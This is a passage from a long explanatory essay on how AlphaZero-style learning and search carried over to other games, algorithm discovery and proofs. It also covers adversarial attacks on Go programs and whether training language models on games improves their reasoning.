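Silver and colleagues list the knowledge someone would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game. It includes the rules, how a finished game is scored, the 19×19 grid, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing after rotation or reflection. Replacing these was nearly enough to produce AlphaZero, which learned other games with the same two-output network, tree search and training on search results.

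For each game, people had to supply the rules and a way to turn positions and moves into numbers. Silver and colleagues represented a position as a stack of grids. In chess, for example, one grid marked the squares with white knights. They used 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The chess network chose among 4,672 possible moves, and the program used the rules to exclude illegal ones. Designing these formats took knowledge of the games but little skill at them. The exact format hardly mattered, since listing chess and shogi moves in a simpler way made training only slightly slower and left the final strength almost the same. The developers adjusted only one setting for each game, the amount of random exploration, based on the typical number of legal moves.

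AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, but used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

The chess result is better evidence than the Go result because chess suits this design less well. The network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. This works well for Go, where a group of stones behaves in much the same way wherever it is, but in chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can attack from the far side of the board. AlphaZero also examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it compensated by using the network to direct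 the search towards promising moves. Averaging the network's judgments of positions also helped, because individual errors partly cancel out. Standard chess search instead looks for the best line against the best replies, so one badly misjudged position can decide its choice.

*Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong (*Learning to Play*, 2026). That is fair if "general" describes the method. But AlphaZero's three games, chess, shogi and Go, all have two players, no hidden information, no element of chance and a definite result, so they are a narrow test of how widely the method applies.

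### Marcus's objection, and MuZero as a test of it

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's description of this work as learning from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) divides what a mind needs into built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing things, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero had a tree search that DeepMind's programmers wrote, along with the rules, the structure of the board, and a network designed to recognise the same pattern in different places. The programmers also used rotations and reflections for Go and then dropped them for AlphaZero, a decision that came from people who knew the games rather than from the program's experience of playing chess.

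This description is correct, and DeepMind's own list of built-in knowledge supports much of it. Marcus went further and argued that the built-in structure was a large part of why the programs played so well. He noted that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no rules and no tree search, assumed that it would have failed at Go, and inferred that the additional structure made the difference. He predicted that DeepMind would probably get worse results if it removed more of the human knowledge, and that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had.

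DeepMind published such a system the following year. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules inside it with three learned functions:

- $h$ turns what the system observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
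- $g$ takes an internal state and a possible move, and returns the next internal state and any immediate reward.
- $f$ takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search judges a position one move ahead by computing $f(g(h(x), a))$, leaving aside the reward, and a position two moves ahead by applying $g$ twice. This is composition of learned parts in the strict sense. During training, the system plays a real game and compares its predictions for up to five moves ahead with what happened and what its searches recommended.

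Training only requires the internal state to contain what the system needs to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the state doesn't have to look like a board. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version that also had to reconstruct what it would observe next. Its model was slightly more accurate, but it played much the same way.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, it set new records for the average and median score, and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. So Marcus's prediction that removing human knowledge would reduce performance was wrong about the rules of the game, because a system could learn a good enough substitute for them by playing.

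He was right about much of the rest. People still wrote the tree search, chose a grid-based network and decided how to encode each kind of input. MuZero also received the legal moves for the current position from the game, though not for the positions it simulated. For Atari, the developers reduced the number of simulations per search from 800 to 50 and changed how the system learned values. His prediction about the combined system is harder to judge, because MuZero has more components than the Atari system and more learned functions than AlphaZero, but less knowledge built in by its programmers than AlphaZero.

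MuZero also provides evidence that search mattered. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced training on search results with a standard method that doesn't use search. The system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. On Atari, search helped mainly during training and added little afterward. The trained system played well even when it simply followed its policy network, and more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain. In Go, search also helped during play, and MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times as much search as in training.

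*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that, in tests, MuZero's learned model predicted the results of different ways of playing less accurately the more the play differed from the games in its training data. In normal use, the policy network reduces the harm by steering the search towards familiar moves, but the inaccuracy still restricts how much MuZero can improve by planning. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it searches using the game's actual rules, which are as accurate for strange positions as for ordinary ones.

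MuZero extended the method to 60 games, but it had to learn each one from its own play at that game. It therefore doesn't address Marcus's other complaint, that nobody had shown one of these programs using what it had learned in one game to play another. MuZero also didn't cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Finding algorithms and proofs

To use the method outside ordinary games, researchers have to turn a problem into something like a game, with positions, moves, a way to work out what each move leads to, and a score.

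Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, did this for matrix multiplication, which computers perform constantly. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. The savings compound because a program can treat a large matrix as a grid of smaller ones and use his method again at each level.

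A three-dimensional table, called a tensor, can record which products of numbers contribute to which entries of the answer when two matrices are multiplied. Each multiplication in an algorithm accounts for one simple piece of the table, and the algorithm is correct if its pieces add up to the whole. DeepMind's AlphaTensor treats the search for an algorithm as a single-player game. The position is the part of the table that remains, each move subtracts one piece, and the game ends when only zeros are left. A shorter game gives a faster algorithm because each move is one multiplication, and adding up the pieces proves that the algorithm is correct. AlphaTensor found algorithms that improved on the best known ones for many matrix sizes.

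The system kept AlphaZero's combination of a learned network and search but had no opponent. People had to supply the table, the set of numbers that moves could use, and a score that favoured short games. The most important human contribution was arguably noticing that the problem could be treated as a game. Weights trained on Go would have had no obvious use, since a Go network takes stones on a 19×19 board as input and returns moves on that board.

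AlphaProof applies the approach to mathematical proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a step in the proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the first step might write them as 2a and 2b. Lean then replaces the goal with showing that 2a + 2b is even, and a second step completes the proof by rewriting the sum as 2(a + b). Lean determines whether each step is allowed and whether the proof is complete. Any complete proof it accepts is correct, even if the approach is unusual.

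Self-play worked so well partly because the opponent improves along with the player. Mathematical proof has no such opponent to keep the difficulty matched to the prover's skill, so AlphaProof needed a very large supply of problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), it trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language. People wrote the mathematics behind many of these statements, so AlphaProof relied much more on existing human work than AlphaZero did.

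AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned their silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad by solving four of the six problems. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that this took several days of computation; human contestants get nine hours. AlphaProof's developers acknowledged that it had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. Even so, this is the most impressive case of the method working in a new domain, because mathematics is much broader than a board game and a prover has far more possible steps to choose from.

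### The systems of 2025 and 2026

DeepMind also traces some of its more recent systems to AlphaGo, but the connection becomes looser. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Apart from Deep Think's Olympiad result, all he says about Gemini is that the latest models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without specifying which.

AlphaEvolve searches for more efficient algorithms by writing computer programs. Hassabis compares this search with AlphaGo's search for the best move, and reports that AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor had worked on the same problem, but its developers first had to turn it into a specially designed game. A system that writes code can work on any task where people can run the code and measure the result. People therefore have less to redesign for each new problem, though they still have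 to provide the measurement.

AlphaZero clearly reused AlphaGo's method, and MuZero and AlphaTensor come close, with modified versions of the training procedure. AlphaProof added language models and a huge collection of problems. For Deep Think and AlphaEvolve, Hassabis's account supports only the weaker conclusion that the general idea of combining a learned model with search was useful again. He mentions approaches, techniques, algorithms and principles, but not trained networks from Go. So none of these systems is evidence that what a network learned about Go helped it with anything else.

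Among the systems that reuse AlphaGo's method, DeepMind's AI co-scientist resembles AlphaGo least. Several agents debate scientific hypotheses, which Hassabis describes as an application of AlphaGo's search and reasoning principles. In a study at Imperial College London, the system analysed decades of publications and arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers there had reached on their own. But a hypothesis in biology can't be verified with a rulebook or a proof checker. People could tell that the system's answer was good only because the Imperial researchers had spent years developing the same hypothesis and testing it in experiments.

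## How trained game players cope with changed or new games

AlphaZero and MuZero learned each game from scratch by playing it. People rarely start over like this. A chess player who tries a version with the pieces shuffled will make mistakes but still play far better than a beginner.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) presented this difference as a challenge for AI. Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. They suggest new goals that anyone who knows the game can attempt straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, finishing close to 300 points without going over, or touching every floe exactly once. DQN, the DeepMind system that had learned 49 Atari games by 2015, had learned only which actions tend to raise the score for a given screen image.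 Lake and colleagues argued that a new goal, or even new colours for the objects, would ruin its play until it trained again.

Their explanation is that people learn how a game works separately from what they are trying to achieve in it. Knowledge of floes and bears is one component and the goal is another, so people can use the old knowledge to plan for a new goal. AlphaZero's components are partly separate in this way. Its search uses the rules of the game, which a programmer could replace, but its network would still suggest moves and judge positions as if the old rules applied. Lake and colleagues made much the same criticism of AlphaGo. Good human players can adapt to Go on a triangular board, or to a version in which the first capture wins, while AlphaGo's developers would need to reprogram and retrain it.

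People also learn new games much faster. DQN practised Frostbite for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two. Later versions of DQN reached 96% of the professional's score. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN brings none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that machines need a way to use what they already know. The obvious approach is to start a network on the new game with the weights it learned on an old one.

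### Moving a network to another board game

Soemers and colleagues, whose Minishogi network beat a network trained on full shogi, had to handle differences in board size and in what the network's inputs and outputs mean before they could transfer weights between games.

For the first problem, they used a network that applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, as AlphaZero's does, so a bigger board needs no extra weights. To predict the winner, the network condenses its results from the whole board into a fixed number of values.

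For the second problem, the researchers used Ludii, a program that describes over 500 games in one common language. Ludii presents a position as a stack of grids, called channels, much as AlphaZero's developers did. The channel for the first player's pieces means the same thing in Hex as in Go, so the researchers copied the weights attached to it. They matched piece types by name or, if the names differed, by how similar their written rules were. Channels with no match got untrained weights, or zeros if the network had to play immediately.

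The networks' move outputs also had to be matched between games. In games such as Go, where players place pieces, one output channel covers all ordinary moves. Games such as chess use 49 channels for different directions and distances. To transfer a network from the first kind of game to the second, the researchers copied the single channel's weights to all 49. There was almost nothing useful to copy in the opposite direction.

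Each transferred network first played without further training against a network that had trained for 20 hours on the new game. It then trained on the new game for 20 hours itself and played again. These are some of the results:

| Trained on | Moved to | Win rate without more training | Win rate after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | Hex, 19×19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 9×9 | 0% | 48% |
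| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row) | 37% | 95% |
| Breakthrough, small hexagonal board | Breakthrough, 8×8 square board | 0% | 95% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

Moving to a larger board worked best without further training, but, as with Minishogi, this was partly because networks get more practice when their games are short. The opponents trained directly on the large boards may also have been weak. In shogi they probably were, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece, won 53% of its games against the network trained on full shogi. The Minishogi network's 97% win rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially as another 20 hours of training on full shogi lowered it to 87%.

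Misère Hex comes closest to the challenge that Lake and colleagues set. A player wins Hex by connecting two sides of the board with a chain of pieces, but loses Misère Hex by doing so. The other rules are the same, and a person needs one sentence of explanation to switch. The Hex network lost every game, even though its search used the correct rules, because the network guiding the search still rated good connections as a way to win. After more training, it won 98% of its games. What it had learned about chains of pieces was apparently still useful once training had corrected which chains it rated as good.

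Starting from old weights could also hurt performance even after long retraining. In Diagonal Hex only diagonal connections count, and a network trained on this game on a 13×13 board still lost every game of ordinary Hex after 20 hours of retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules are too different, or that the network's forecasts were badly wrong at first because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. Some of the other failures may have been due to chance. On an 11×11 board, the retrained network won 6% of its games in one experiment and 42% in another. The experiments differed only in an adjustment to network size that should have had no effect here.

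The successes after retraining also need a caveat, because the transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for only 20. The 95% win rate shows that training on Gomoku was useful preparation for Connect6, but training on Connect6 for all 40 hours might have worked even better.

### Rules carry over further than strategy

A low win rate can mean either that a network has misunderstood the new game or that it understands the rules but plays badly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured understanding of the rules and quality of play separately. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 528 million chess positions, each labelled with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The model reads a text description of the board and picks a move without any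 search, and nothing prevents it from picking an illegal move.

Before training the model, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. They made up less than 0.5% of the data. After training, the researchers tested the model on these positions and on stranger ones.

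| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
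| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The model completely solved 54.7% of the unusual puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. But each puzzle has one move that is clearly better than the rest, which probably makes it easier to find. In positions from real games, the model chose the best move 56% of the time when there were no extra pieces and 30% of the time when there were. Extra pieces also halved how often it chose one of the top three moves. Positions with extra pieces tend to come from late in the game, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is a better guide than the puzzles to how the model copes with unusual boards in general.

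The last row comes from boards the researchers invented, with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights against a lone black king. The model usually made legal moves, but they matched Stockfish's about as often as random legal moves might. White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves should win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a blunder, but the results give little evidence that the model was planning.

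The gap between rules and strategy makes sense because they require different things. A bishop moves diagonally until something blocks it, however many queens are on the board. A model that has learned how each piece moves can therefore apply this to boards it has never seen, which is compositional generalisation. The model's four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles fit this explanation. All four exposed the king to attack by moving a piece that was shielding it, and whether such a move is legal depends on several pieces at once. The model still handled the other 338 puzzles containing a shielding piece correctly.

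The best move can depend on every piece on the board, so adding one queen may change it completely. Stockfish finds the best move by calculating what would happen next. The transformer learned to imitate the results of that calculation on ordinary boards, but it didn't learn a procedure that it could use on unusual boards.

Whole games showed the same pattern. Chess960 shuffles the back row of pieces at the start and keeps the other rules. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer came third out of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, though 99.4% of its Chess960 moves were legal. The difference was much smaller on the chess website Lichess, where the model was rated above 48.5% of players at standard chess and 42.9% at Chess960. Stockfish calculates its moves in either game, but Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised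 openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them too, which would explain the smaller difference.

Horde differs more from ordinary chess. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The transformer moved legally 96% of the time but came last in its tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. The wins as Black are weak evidence that it adapted to the new goal. Its input didn't describe that goal, and capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess, so what it had already learned was useful in Horde too.

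### Opponents that search for weaknesses

A player can also meet unfamiliar positions when the rules stay the same, if the opponent plays strangely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Each program, called an adversary, trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

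The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary. This one won 97% of its games even when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of the time.

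The adversary was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. A player captures connected stones by filling every empty point next to them, whatever shape they form. KataGo's network somehow misjudged rings. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the whole ring.

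Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other people used the same trick against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness was a general misunderstanding that these programs shared with KataGo.

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so in principle it could find that the ring was in danger. But the network guides the search, and if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would capture it. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it took a lot of computation and did not fully fix the problem. Using one component to check another works less well when both depend on the same mistaken evaluation.

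In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun adding positions with rings to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't legally recapture.

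The researchers next trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat KataGo again. The final version of KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary, but a new adversary won 81% of games against it when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. Training the new adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended KataGo. The attack was much weaker when KataGo searched more, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

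The last defence used a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its pattern detectors, which each cover a small area, might have learned a way of judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost 78% of its games against a ring attack. They now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose, but their experiments can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

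KataGo saw a great many examples and learned to handle particular rings, but it still failed on new variations. The later attacks used rings of different sizes with different stones inside. These differences barely matter to human players, who can teach the defence to a novice. KataGo's failures suggest that it learned a collection of shapes to watch for instead of the simple principle that they share.

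Chess models have a similar weakness and can even be led to make illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained transformers that see only the moves so far and have to work out where the pieces are. On test games, the models trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then gave them an opponent that chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. Against this opponent, one of the most reliable models, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in about 39% of its games. This rose to 67% when each side began with ten random moves, and to 86% when each began with 30.

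The high scores of Mészáros and colleagues' model may therefore reflect its performance on typical unusual boards more than on the worst ones. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because their model was given the whole board, didn't have to keep track of how the pieces got there, and faced no opponent trying to confuse it.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that a simple decoder could often read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they steered the model trained on human games into illegal moves by trying to confuse this decoder, about 80% of those moves were illegal even on the decoded board. The network contained enough information to reject the moves but apparently didn't use it, so a component can exist inside a network without being connected to the decisions it is relevant to.

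### Training on many games

If a network trained on one game learns habits that only suit that game, training it on many might force it to learn something more general. Lake and colleagues describe an early attempt, Actor-Mimic, which learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18 hours of play for each game. It then learned new games faster than an untrained network, taking roughly 5 to 9 hours of play to reach scores that might otherwise have taken 18 to 23. Lake and colleagues informally estimated that people needed a few minutes to reach similar scores.

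DeepMind went much further in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates new games by varying the landscape, objects and goals. After practising on hundreds of thousands of games, its agents could earn at least some reward in every test game that a person could complete, none of which had appeared in training. Earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. The games also shared the same physics, and their goals combined the same small set of conditions, such as being near a certain object, so a new game was largely a new combination of familiar parts.

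XLand answers part of the Frostbite challenge. Its agents received the goal as an input along with their observations, so a new goal didn't necessarily require new training. DQN and the Hex networks had no input for specifying a changed goal. How a system receives its goal may affect its ability to cope with a new one as much as the number of games it has played.

DeepMind's AdA, from 2023, played games whose rules were partly hidden. It had several attempts at each game and a memory of its earlier attempts. On new games from an extended version of XLand, it improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as human players, while its weights stayed fixed. This is much closer to how people pick up Frostbite, but AdA's new games came from the same generator as its practice games. It had learned how to explore one large family of games, and its results are no evidence that it could have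 learned a game outside that family, such as chess.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, plays commercial video games with different graphics, controls and aims. It combines Gemini with training on how people play, and takes instructions in ordinary language. It completed more tasks than the first SIMA in two games left out of its game training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. But Gemini's training data almost certainly included a lot of text about Minecraft, so the game was new to SIMA 2 only in that it had not been trained to play it. Games written for a test, like those in ARC-AGI-3, make it easier to tell whether a system is working out a new game or relying on what people have written about it.

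## Whether training on games improves a language model's other reasoning

SIMA 2 used a language model's general knowledge to play games. Several research groups have tried the reverse, training a language model on games to see whether it gets better at mathematics, science questions or logic puzzles. A language model trained on poker can also attempt an algebra problem because it reads and writes text. The same test would not work on AlphaZero, whose network takes in a board and returns only moves and a forecast of the game's result.

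### How a language model learns by playing itself

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained language models on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation games written out as text. In Kuhn Poker, two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of three, and then either can bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods that each values differently. On its turn, the model receives the game state and its role, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which a program extracts and carries out. Both players use the same weights, as in AlphaGo Zero's training.

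The games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. As in AlphaZero, the players are rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training could simply make everything the winner wrote more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

That would give too much credit to whoever had the better seat. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, and will win more often even if both players reason equally well. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results, called a baseline, for each game $G$ and role $p$, and rewards only the difference from it:

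$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

$R_p$ is player $p$'s result, $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $A_{G,p}$ is the number that training uses. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe has averaged +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as about +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second, so the model learns more from an unexpected win than from an expected one.

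Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it answered with little more than "bet". Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, it kept writing out its reasoning at length, and its score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the uncorrected rewards. Their result suggests that training on games helps only while the model keeps reasoning in words, which it doesn't really need to do to win at tic-tac-toe.

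### What SPIRAL's models gained

Six of SPIRAL's eight benchmarks test mathematics, and the other two test science and general knowledge. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to compare imitation with self-play. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
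| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games together. Kuhn Poker uses only three cards and has very little strategy to learn, so the model probably learned something about how to work through a problem.

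Liu and colleagues think the model learned general habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to check 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems for three such habits. Late in training, the model went through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect, since most mathematics problems don't involve chance. Scores rose as the habits became more common, but nobody tested whether the habits caused the rise.

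They also suggest that different games teach different skills. The model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game about risk, against the models trained only on tic-tac-toe or negotiation. But those two models each won about 98% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they probably had the skills the game needs.

The evidence for self-play itself is better. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark scores improved less than with self-play and then levelled off. It had apparently found weaknesses in that opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random didn't help.

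### Why a win can reward the wrong habit

A player can win a hand of poker by thinking "the king usually wins, so bet", or by listing the cards the opponent might hold and calculating the expected payoff of each choice. SPIRAL rewards both equally, though only the second method is useful in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, call this problem "domain specificity". They call a second problem "contextual stasis". The rules and setting of a game stay fixed, so a player can get by with shallow, repetitive reasoning, whereas in a mathematics problem each intermediate result changes what there is to do next.

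Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in each game and adjust the reward:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + \beta\,\psi$$

$A_{\text{game}}$ is SPIRAL's reward after subtracting the baseline. The grade $\varphi$ runs from 0, for reasoning that makes sense only in the game being played, to 1, for reasoning that would work anywhere. The grade $\psi$ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The value of $\beta$ is 0.2. If a win gives an $A_{\text{game}}$ of 0.6 but $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both 0, the win has no effect on training.

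Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games in this way, and reran SPIRAL with its original code for comparison. On the eight benchmarks that SPIRAL used, the model averaged 33.1% before training, 37.5% after SPIRAL and 43.3% after Stratagem. SPIRAL gained 4.4 points in the rerun, less than half of the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported. The rerun used two processors, while the original used eight more powerful ones, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the benchmarks are small. Stratagem raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, but that test has 30 questions, so the model went from three correct answers to six.

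Stratagem's extra gain is also weaker evidence about games than it looks, because the instructions to GPT-4 ask for case analysis, expected values and general principles, which are useful in mathematics. The model reasoned while playing games, but people and GPT-4 decided which kinds of reasoning to reward. A plain win-or-loss reward, as used in SPIRAL, also teaches some habits that aren't specific to games. Five annotators who didn't know which model wrote each text rated how abstract its reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06.

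### How much the games themselves contribute

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, tested whether training on more games would help more, and included the controls that the earlier work lacked. They had GPT-5 write new two-player games by filling in templates based on SPIRAL's three. In one, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. In another, each player adds up their cards and divides the sum by a fixed number, and the larger remainder wins. A second model programmed each game from its written description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions produced different results. Of 80 proposed games, 26 passed all the checks. With the original three, these made 29 families, which the researchers expanded into 336 variants by changing the rules, board sizes and notation.

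Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. This distillation raised the smaller model's score on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning from 45.5% to 62.5%. The smaller model then played against itself, which raised its score to 64.9%.

The rise from distillation looks like strong evidence for games until one compares it with the controls. Each used the same teacher and about the same amount of training text:

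| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17 points from training on GameSmith's games and 15.3 from imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems, so the games account for 1.7 points, a tenth of the gain. Their share was larger for GLM, which gained 10.8 points from the games, 3.3 more than from the ordinary problems. Mistral gained 5.8 points more from the ordinary problems than from the games.

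Another control kept the games and the teacher's moves but deleted the teacher's reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8%, well below where it started, because the model had learned to answer without reasoning first. The useful part of the data was evidently the teacher's reasoning, much of which came from the teacher's own earlier training.

The comparison is still fairly impressive because the games included no mathematics problems, while 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. The ordinary problems also came with answers written by people or taken from existing datasets. Yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7% on the mathematics benchmarks after training on GameSmith's games and 40.6% after training on the ordinary problems. So a model can improve at mathematics by imitating good reasoning about another subject, though that subject doesn't have to be a game.

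Adding more kinds of games helped more than adding more games. With the amount of training text fixed, the average score rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23, and the largest gain came between 4 and 8. With all 29 families, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3%, and more made no difference. Distillation improved logical reasoning most, by 28.5 points, and knowledge least, by 6.7. The new games helped Qwen3-4B-Base more than SPIRAL's games did, mainly in mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of their betting and negotiation games need arithmetic to work out the score, so the teacher's reasoning contained more calculation. This fits a modest view of transfer, in which practice improves the skills it uses.

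Self-play needed a new baseline because training now returned to each variant only rarely, which left SPIRAL's running averages out of date. The new method, CRAB, plays each chosen variant five times. For each play, it combines the average result of the other four, $\bar{y}$, with a forecast $m$ based on the rules, the board size and the seat:

$$b = \frac{4\bar{y} + 4m}{4 + 4}$$

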